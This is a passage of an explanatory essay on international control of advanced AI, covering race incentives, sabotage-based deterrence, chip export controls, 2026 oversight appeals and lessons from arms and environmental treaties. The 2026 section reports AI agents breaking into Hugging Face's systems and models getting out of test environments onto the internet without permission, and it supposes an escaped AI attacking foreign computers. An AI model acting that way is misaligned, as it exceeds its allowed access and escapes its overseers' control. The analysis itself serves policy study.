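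| One country's choice | 10% risk: rival holds back | 10% risk: rival races | 1% risk: rival holds back | 1% risk: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | −100 | 50 | −10 |
| Race | −10 | −55 | 89 | 39.5 |

If the risk is 10 per cent, a country does better to match its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 43 per cent chance that its rival will. Neither country wants to race if the other holds back, so good verification might be enough to keep both to an agreement.

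If the risk is 1 per cent, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The agreement would then need penalties as well as verification, because detecting cheating would not remove the incentive to cheat. With these figures, a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back once the risk exceeds about 4.5 per cent.

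The argument for mutual restraint is weaker in practice than in theory because each government acts on its own estimate of the risk. President Donald Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, and a leader who believes that would see little reason to hold back.

### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of enforcement that needs no treaty. They argued that a state on the verge of dominating the world through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage its project first. Each great power would know this and hold back. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction.

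A state would begin with spying, to learn how far its rival had got. It could then secretly damage the rival's training runs, for example by hacking them or bribing an employee. If that failed, it could openly attack power stations or the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to say in advance what they would do at each stage. They also suggested building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and recommended keeping chips and model weights from terrorists.

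This scheme appeals because no government has to trust a rival's promise. It is hard to punish a great power for breaking a treaty, but the United States and China each have the means to hack the other. Supporters of a ban have taken the idea seriously. Another MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), considers how likely a "Threat of Sabotage" regime is and how governments could make it more stable.

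The comparison with nuclear deterrence has serious weaknesses. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a dangerous AI project looks much like an ordinary one until late in its development. Spies might notice a huge new data centre but miss a better training method. A government that misjudged its rival's progress could attack too soon or too late. Attacking a data centre would not destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere. Bombing one in China or the United States would also risk nuclear war, so a threat to do it might not be believable.

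Sabotage could also make AI projects harder to monitor, as the strikes on Iran did with its nuclear programme. At best, sabotage would give researchers more time to work out how to control superintelligence. Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay of 22 November 2026 that he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people.

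### Export controls and their leaks

The United States already restricts other countries' AI without their consent. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. Its rules also cover many foreign-made chips if they are made with American technology, which nearly all advanced chip factories use. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States can therefore restrict China's access without its agreement, but needs help from a few allies to do so.

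The controls have limited China's computing power, but its AI models are not far behind. According to *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. The controls also have several gaps.

- **Smuggling.** The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Its middle estimate was 140,000.
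- **Renting.** A Chinese company can use chips in a data centre in another country without importing them.
- **Chinese production.** Huawei and other companies make their own AI chips, though they are less powerful and China cannot make enough of them.
- **Imitation.** Chinese companies can train models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation, and copy techniques that American companies have already shown to work.
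- **American sales.** The United States has licensed some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100.

Imitating American companies may matter as much to Chinese AI as chips do. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice the present gap, if it could not follow American companies closely.

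A control that aims to preserve a lead can still work if some chips are smuggled. A ban like MIRI's could tolerate far less smuggling, because less than 1% of those 140,000 chips would be enough to complete a forbidden training run in a month.

Export controls could also help secure an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to bring China into a deal that binds both countries. This would only work if China believed that the restrictions would end once it agreed. Many American supporters of export controls want them to preserve the American lead, so China has reason to doubt that the restrictions would end.

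After the American elections of November 2026, 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* predicted majorities from both parties for tighter chip controls and stronger action against smuggling. If Trump vetoed such a bill, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats would have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

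Export law can also apply to a finished model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting down both models for everyone (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 30 June.

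One government had switched off a product worldwide in a few hours, without a treaty or another country's agreement. Anthropic said the order did not explain the security concern in detail, and governments whose citizens relied on the models had no say. Such an order works only if the model runs on computers the company controls. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download, and no government can recall all the copies.

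### What governments accepted in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Minval Politika says Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported that their models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission.

On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for international oversight. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

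The list on the website that day had 22 signatories from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), from the Finnish president's office, gives the same count. Some reports, including InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), mistakenly referred to 22 countries. More leaders joined later, and PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) put the number at more than 30 by the end of October.

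Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list, and that the appeal is not binding and sets no technical thresholds. InfoCom reports that Stubb told Politico he would like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left its form open because some governments distrust the UN. The organisers decided not to ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development, which made the appeal easier to sign but left out the main thing a treaty like MIRI's would require.

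The UN Security Council discussed AI two days later, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed it. The United States said it "totally rejects" what it called a globalist scheme. China spoke against technological monopoly, which fits its long dispute with the United States over chips. These positions conflict because the United States opposes common control, while China opposes American control. Either country could veto a Council order to accept inspection.

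The United States and China have made more progress with each other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes talks on AI safety as one of the main results of Trump's May 2026 summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing. Beijing announced the talks, but Washington issued no matching statement, and no single American agency was in charge of them. On 25 September, after another summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

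If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, the American government could use such a channel to explain what had happened before China treated the attack as an act of war. But each government would decide what to report, and neither could inspect the other's data centres. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures in case the two governments later want a stricter agreement.

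France, which had not joined the September appeal, hosted the next one. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, to publish non-sensitive findings, and to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under independent evaluation. The declaration creates no international inspectors or penalties, so enforcement depends on each country's laws.

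Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. It goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) describes that understanding as requiring human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

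Without a text, outsiders cannot tell what the Shenzhen understanding requires. It might require an officer to approve each target, or only require a person to switch the system on. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supported the understanding but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions humans must make. Even with a clear definition, compliance would be difficult to verify, because a weapon looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target.

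| | Does it bind states? | Does it verify anything? | Does it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September call | No | Asks for testing and suggests an institution | No |
| Security Council meeting | No | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and channel | No known treaty duty | States choose what to report | No |
| Paris declaration | Political promises only | Independent evaluation of companies under national authorities | No |
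| Shenzhen understanding | No written text | No | No |

On 24 November, Chinese and Western experts published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on past US-China cooperation to explore how far the two countries could verify each other's promises about AI.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that the call would have little effect on policy, largely because of American opposition. With less than a month left before that deadline, governments had not agreed on any red lines. The next big AI summit is in Geneva in June 2027.

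### The case for global control

Supporters of global control argue that no country can contain the risk alone. The Paris declaration takes this position, as do Scher and colleagues, who argue that other developers will continue if only the cautious ones stop. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a worldwide ban in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. He argues that national testing rules would not be enough because nobody has a technical method for controlling AI much smarter than people.

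Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a narrower version of the argument. He wants democracies to slow AI development, but only by as much as their lead over China allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, the need for a deal with China will always be a reason to do nothing at home.

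The ChinaTalk analysis argues that an American slowdown might not let China overtake. If imitation gives Chinese companies about six months of progress, and American companies held back their new models for an extra six months, the Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of models to learn from, and the gap might not change much. Limiting American computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. On this view, the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for China.

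The estimates are uncertain, partly because spies could still steal models that companies had not released. They also apply only to a slowdown. A permanent American ban would eventually let other countries take the lead, so it would still need the agreement that MIRI proposes.

### The case against it

Some critics say global control would come too late or fail. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, welcomed the aim of the September call but objected that negotiating a world agreement would take years while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This could restrain the leading companies sooner than a treaty, but it would not restrain developers in countries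 unwilling to prosecute them.

A treaty that relied on independent national regulators would also fit badly with China's political system, in which the Communist Party has authority over every regulator. Foreign inspectors with access to chips might solve this problem, but neither government has so far been willing to accept them.

Others think global control would be harmful even if it worked. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, says that no realistic understanding of the technology supports fears of a machine takeover. It argues that AI is more likely to protect humanity than to destroy it, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines against engineered viruses or deal with asteroids. A ban could therefore increase other existential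 risks.

This is a drawback of a ban, though the reply somewhat overstates it. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, so the loss would be whatever better models could have added. A system's usefulness also does not show whether people could control it, and if they could not, its skill at designing vaccines would give little protection.

The powers needed to enforce a ban are also dangerous. The coalition's police and intelligence agencies would search for private computers, and its inspectors would question scientists about their research. A government could use those powers against its opponents. The two states on the Council could also relax the limits for themselves while keeping them for everyone else, and other countries would have little recourse because those two would be the coalition's strongest members.

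## What the cases share and where they differ

A remedy that depends on other states can stall at any of six steps. Governments may decline to sign an agreement, fail to ratify it, keep inspectors out, avoid naming a violator, avoid punishing one, or withdraw from the agreement. The table separates biological from chemical weapons and ozone from climate because the treaties in each pair fared so differently.

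| Remedy | States able to defeat it | Inspectors' access | Penalty | Way out | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy plan, 1946 | The US or the Soviet Union | Planned only | Planned, with no veto | Never settled | Before signature |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Any state able to build a bomb | Declared sites; more under a voluntary protocol | UN sanctions, open to veto | Three months' notice | Access (Iran); penalty and exit (North Korea) |
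| Biological weapons ban | Any state able to make a contagious weapon | None | UN action, open to veto | Three months' notice | Access |
| Chemical weapons ban | Any state able to make the weapons | Declared sites; others by challenge | Loss of treaty rights; UN action, open to veto | 90 days' notice | Access and penalty (Syria) |
| Pandemic rules | The state where an outbreak begins | Only by consent | None | Reject new rules by a deadline | Access (China); the 2025 agreement, before signature |
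| Ozone treaty | A few large producers | None; customs records and air samples | Trade bans on outsiders; loss of treaty rights | A year's notice, after four years | It has not stalled |
| Climate treaties | The largest emitters | None; states report their emissions | Kyoto: a larger later cut. Paris: none | A year's notice, after three years | Ratification and exit |
| Limits on advanced AI | The US or China; later, perhaps many others | None | None | Nothing binding to leave | Before signature |

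### Patterns and exceptions

The number of states a policy needs does not reliably predict whether it will succeed. The 1946 plan depended mainly on two great powers and failed before anyone signed, while every member of the United Nations has joined the ozone treaty. Needing only a few states helps only if others can offer them enough to agree or penalize them enough for refusing. The number needed may also grow. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that unregulated suppliers of made-to-order DNA in any country could become safe havens, so a rule that at first covers a few suppliers may eventually need every state to enforce it.

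The proposals that would have constrained great powers most, such as the Baruch Plan and the 2001 biological weapons protocol, were never signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the main exception, because it lets foreign inspectors into the great powers' territory and gives none of them special status. But chemical weapons had little military value for states that already had nuclear ones, so these governments gave up much less than the Baruch Plan would have required.

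Once a treaty was in force, the most common obstacle was getting access. Iran, Syria and China all belonged to systems of inspection or reporting, but each controlled the places investigators most needed to see. Inspectors got much freer access in Iraq after its defeat in 1991 and in Syria after the fall of Assad.

Accusing a state of a violation can set back the accuser's own aims. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The IAEA's Board showed similar reluctance over Iran. It found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but did not report the finding to the Security Council until September 2026. No state had used the chemical treaty's challenge inspections by 2025, which also fits the argument.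 An accusation can also end the only monitoring in place. When the United States accused North Korea of secret enrichment in 2002, the freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme collapsed and the inspectors had to leave.

Wherever punishment depended on the Security Council, a permanent member could prevent it. Governments avoided the veto twice, with the snapback of sanctions on Iran and the 2018 vote that let the OPCW assign blame in Syria. Both procedures worked as written but had little effect, because Russia and China would not apply the sanctions and Assad could stay in power without Syria's vote in the OPCW. The ozone treaty's trade bans did not need the Council's approval, because each party could apply them at its own border.

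Few governments have left these treaties, partly because they seldom need to. Iran, for example, has kept inspectors out of most of its sites while remaining a party. Arms agreements between the great powers have been less durable. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three that governments have abandoned, covering intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe. Russia also suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

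### Is sovereignty the cause?

Sovereignty gives every government in the table the right to refuse, but it doesn't explain why some of them use it. Krasner's phrase "organized hypocrisy" suggests that governments act on their interests and invoke sovereignty when it suits them. The American record supports him. Baruch dismissed "narrow sovereignty" in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. In 2025 the United States rejected new health rules in the name of sovereignty, and a few months later threatened other governments to stop them from voting for a shipping levy. Russia has been no more consistent. It blocked the inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria but demanded one into laboratories in Ukraine.

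Domestic politics matters too. The Council on Foreign Relations says the United States often signs treaties without ratifying them because of sovereignty concerns and other factors, including business interests, lobbying, and the requirement that two-thirds of the Senate approve.

To separate the right to refuse from the wish to refuse, we can look at cases in which only one changed. Iraq lost much of its right to refuse after 1991. Saddam Hussein's government was no keener on inspection than before, but inspectors dismantled most of its nuclear programme. Syria after 2024 had the same legal rights as under Assad, but its new government wanted the inspectors to come. South Korea kept its freedom to stay out of the ozone treaty and joined once staying out threatened its exports.

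These comparisons are imperfect, because Iraq was under severe sanctions and Syria's new rulers had a reason to expose the crimes of the old ones. Even so, the cases suggest that a state needs both the right to refuse and the wish to do so, and that removing either can be enough to end a refusal. Nobody can take away a great power's right to refuse without risking a war, so in practice only its wish to refuse can change.

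The two are also hard to separate completely, because a government may value its independence for its own sake. Stalin opposed foreign missions partly because he thought contact with outsiders would weaken his rule. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) goes further, arguing that nuclear weapons have become part of how some states see themselves. On this view, a government may keep them even when they endanger its own survival, because giving them up would threaten its identity.

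This could explain why fear of nuclear war has not led to disarmament. But a government might also keep its weapons because it believes they deter attack, and it would behave in much the same way. South Africa gave up its bombs when its security and its politics were both changing, so that case doesn't show which explanation is right. Lewis-Jones accepts that states will protect humanity's survival only if they come to see it as part of their own national security.

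### Inspection and military secrets

A government may want an arms agreement and still have a good reason to keep inspectors out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival often also reveals information the rival could use in a war. In the paper's model, one state might arm and another monitors it. The monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

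The first requirement can be written as an inequality. In any period, let τ be the chance of detecting secret arming that has not yet succeeded, λ the chance that the arming succeeds, and k its cost. Let G be what the cheating state gains if it succeeds, compared with its position as a punished cheat. Let S be the value that the two states would lose between them if the agreement collapsed. If the states do not discount the future, cheating does not pay when:

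[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the most a cheat could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. In the model, successful arming is always discovered, because the new weapons become known. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus the cost of arming.

Suppose S is 20, G is 60, k is 2 and λ is 0.2. The right side is then 10, and the chance of detection must be at least 37.5 per cent. If spies and satellites provide only a 20 per cent chance, inspectors have to make up the difference. If the weapon is quicker to build and λ is 0.3, the required chance rises to about 71 per cent.

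Now suppose that any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would also show the watching state where to strike, and that that state would then prefer to attack. For the slower weapon, any chance of detection between 37.5 and 50 per cent would suit both states, but no level of inspection would suit both for the quicker one.

Without this danger, Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. Perfect inspection would expose a cheating state at once, leaving it no better off than with no agreement. By complying, both states would save the cost of an arms race.

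The evidence comes from three periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow its government. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would expose its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspection to make sure Germany remained weaker than France. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

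The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but secrecy did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, so other arms races may have had different causes.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations.

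A rough calculation shows how much the four extra visits might have helped inspectors. Suppose that seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in the Soviet Union in a year and that five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 28 per cent chance of including at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. Inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors, which would raise both chances, but they might find no evidence even at the site of a test. For Khrushchev, seven visits would also have meant more than twice as many opportunities for espionage.

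The governments did not resolve the dispute, or their other differences over inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. In August they signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. As Coe and Vaynman would predict, the ban left out underground tests, which needed inspectors. Both sides went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

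The dispute is imperfect evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory. A government that offered three inspections had already accepted some risk of espionage, and the American demand had to satisfy sceptical senators as well as military planners. Coe and Vaynman reply that such domestic opposition itself results from the trade-off, since hawks would have less to object to if the other side could safely allow thorough inspection.

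### Where secrecy explains less

The danger to military secrets helps to explain several of the arms cases in the table, including why the biological treaty has no inspectors. A survey of Soviet atomic plants would have shown the American air force where to bomb, and Iran has the same fear about its uranium. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), as summarised in War on the Rocks, contrasts missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, while a fermenter can serve a brewery, a vaccine maker or a weapons programme, so inspectors would have to look much more closely.

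AI data centres have some features of both. They are large and use a lot of electricity, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, scientists and intelligence agencies. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country could gather computing power in a crisis, or which sites do military work. War on the Rocks adds that better AI would help inspectors detect a forbidden run and also infer secrets from the same records, perhaps years after collecting them.

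The theory explains less about how states respond once they detect cheating. In the model, the watching state withdraws its concessions or retaliates when it finds a violation. The IAEA found evidence against North Korea in 1992, but the country's neighbours and the great powers could not agree on a penalty they were willing to impose, and more inspection would not have solved that problem.

The model also assumes the states can divide what they save by avoiding an arms race. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that verification matters only if both sides are open to a deal. A country that expected AI to give it permanent dominance might reject any deal its rivals could offer. According to War on the Rocks, the leader in such a race would likewise have little reason to accept monitoring.

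Governments can also change their minds when their domestic politics change, though this is little help to a negotiator who needs an agreement this year. A 2026 book by Vaynman, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly suggest that the Baruch Plan might have had a better chance if Stalin had died in 1945.

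Military secrecy matters much less outside arms control. Climate negotiators can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use without entering a military base, but they still cannot agree on a penalty. China's refusal to release the records of 174 early patients may have protected officials from blame, but the records would have had little military value.

### Inability and unclear rules

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes proposed a more hopeful explanation in *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that states usually intend to keep their treaties, and that most violations come from vague rules, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change an economy. They therefore preferred technical help, clearer reporting and patient discussion to punishment. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes their later judgement that trying to put sanctions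 into treaties "is largely a waste of time".

Their account fits some of the cases well. Russia missed its ozone deadline in 1996 because its economy had collapsed. The 2005 health rules did not make clear whether Indonesia had to share virus samples. The illegal CFC-11 in eastern China came from private firms breaking Chinese law. *Strengthening the Global Environmental Treaty System*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the offices running environmental treaties rarely have enough technical staff to check what governments report, and that some countries pass the required laws but cannot enforce them.

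Misunderstood rules and a lack of administrative capacity do not explain the weapons cases well. The Soviet Union did not misread the Biological Weapons Convention when it built Biopreparat, and Assad's government had enough skilled officials to delay inspectors for years. Deliberate violations may be rare among all treaty violations, but they matter more where a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

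In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave a more general reply, arguing that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require little of their members. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changed what states would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties create stronger temptations to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

Compliance rates can make a treaty that changes nothing look better than one that reduces emissions. Suppose a country would emit 95 million tonnes of a gas without a treaty. If the treaty allows 100 million, the country complies without changing anything. If the treaty allows 60 million and the country emits 70 million, it breaks the rule but emits 25 million tonnes less than it would have without the treaty.

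Kyoto partly supports this criticism, since the collapse of Soviet industry had made several countries' targets easy to meet. The ozone treaty doesn't clearly support either side. It required deep cuts and achieved high compliance, but it combined trade penalties with generous help, so we can't tell from its success which mattered more. Russia's case in the 1990s was also mixed, since it received money while other governments restricted its exports.

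### Evidence from 224 studies of treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to settle such questions with statistics. The team screened 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and used 82 of them in its statistical analysis. Its plan, published beforehand in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included comparisons by policy field and by enforcement mechanism. This made it harder to choose only the comparisons that gave striking results.

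Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman. Some may have done harm; for example, studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour. The summary suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

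The team also compared four features of the treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. This seems to favour Downs and his co-authors over the Chayeses.

But the finding rests on very few treaties. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that only two of the five environmental treaties had an enforcement mechanism, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security did. The study therefore compared two environmental treaties with 31 others, most of them in different fields. If those two had other advantages, such as cheap substitutes for a banned product, the analysis could easily have attributed the effects of those advantages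 to enforcement.

Trade treaties add little support for the finding. Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, but Mathieu Poirier, one of the team, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work* that these treaties worked whether or not they had such mechanisms. Countries may comply with trade agreements because trade benefits both sides.

Another limit of the method is that it mixes the size of an effect with the precision of its measurement. The studies measured very different things, from child labour to foreign investment, so the team made the results comparable by converting each one into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). An improvement of 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.25 gives a Z of 4, while an improvement of 20 per cent with a standard error of 10 gives a Z of only 2. A high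 Z means that an effect is probably real, but the effect may still be small.

A treaty may also have worked even if studies find no measurable effect, especially if it is a security treaty. To measure the effect of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, researchers would need to know how many states would have built nuclear weapons without it. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the ideal experiment would compare the real world with one in which the treaty never existed. Another CSIS analysis, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, concludes from other evidence that the treaty probably restrained proliferation by making it harder to carry out and easier to stop.

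The synthesis found that treaties negotiated by larger groups tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weakened the text to satisfy everyone. It also found that studies measuring change from the date of signature reported larger effects than those measuring from ratification. Hoffman wrote that studies of a treaty's entry into force found no effect. He and his colleagues infer that the negotiations themselves change what governments regard as normal. But governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the earlier decision would explain the apparent effect of the treaty.

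The synthesis therefore moderately supports the view that penalties help, but it gives little guidance on how to write a penalty that a great power would accept. It covered 53 of roughly 250,000 treaties, and a treaty on advanced AI or engineered viruses might not work like any of them.

### Risks with little or no law

The cases in the table concern risks that governments have at least tried to control together. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) covers a wider range. This survey of international law, written in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, divides the hazards that could kill at least a tenth of humanity into eight groups, including asteroids, huge volcanic eruptions and risks that nobody has yet identified.

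International law covers several of the main hazards, including nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually lacks clear means of enforcement. The cases share this weakness. No central body has the power to coordinate the response to these hazards or to look for new ones. Resources also bear little relation to the danger. The organisation that oversees the chemical weapons treaty had about 500 staff and an annual budget of around €70 million, while the biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people.

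The cases are less typical in that they all have treaties or at least official negotiations. Rhodes and Kemp found no international law that directly governed the development of AI with broadly human-level abilities, and none written specifically for solar geoengineering. Climate law was extensive, but it focused on likely outcomes and had no mechanism for responding quickly if part of the climate system approached a sudden, irreversible change. If nobody has proposed a rule for a risk, states have had no occasion to refuse one. Their survey is out of date on AI and pandemics, though the agreements governments have reached since include few penalties.

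Asteroids are a different kind of exception. Rhodes and Kemp judged that the existing arrangements worked reasonably well for finding dangerous objects and preparing to deflect them, although they were mostly informal and relied on scientists and national space agencies. Cooperation is easier because no country gains by hiding an asteroid. The main weakness was that the work might suffer if a major partner withdrew. There were also few plans for surviving an impact.

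## Proposals to limit what states may refuse

Proposals to limit a state's right to refuse range from a new reading of existing law to a world government. The mildest would need no new treaty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

### A duty that states may already have

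Druzin and his co-authors, three law professors in Hong Kong, rely on general law because no treaty deals with this danger. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI was the first binding treaty on the technology, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's survival, but they generally accept that the risk is not zero.
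2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The best-known version appears in the Rio Declaration on the environment, from 1992.
3. States have since applied the principle to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, so it has become a general principle of law that also covers AI.
4. Human rights law requires states to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it. Together with the precautionary principle, this duty requires them to regulate AI before anyone can prove the danger.

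The third step is the weakest, and Druzin and colleagues record the doubts about it in their footnotes. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. A WTO panel added in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The Rio wording also removes an excuse for delay, which is not quite the same as creating a duty to act.

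The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the precautionary principle can forbid both regulation and inaction, since either may carry uncertain risks. For example, strict limits on AI might delay a defence against an engineered virus. Extinction deserves special weight because nobody can recover from it, but this doesn't help much in choosing between regulation and inaction if either might lead to extinction.

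Even a clear legal duty would leave governments free to decide how to fulfil it, and a government could pass a weak law on testing and claim to have complied. The argument would probably have most effect in national courts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it upheld an order to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by 25 per cent. But the court could draw on broad scientific agreement about climate change, and the Dutch government obeyed its judges. China has signed the main UN treaty protecting the right to life but has never ratified it.

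### Investigators, a declaration and criminal trials

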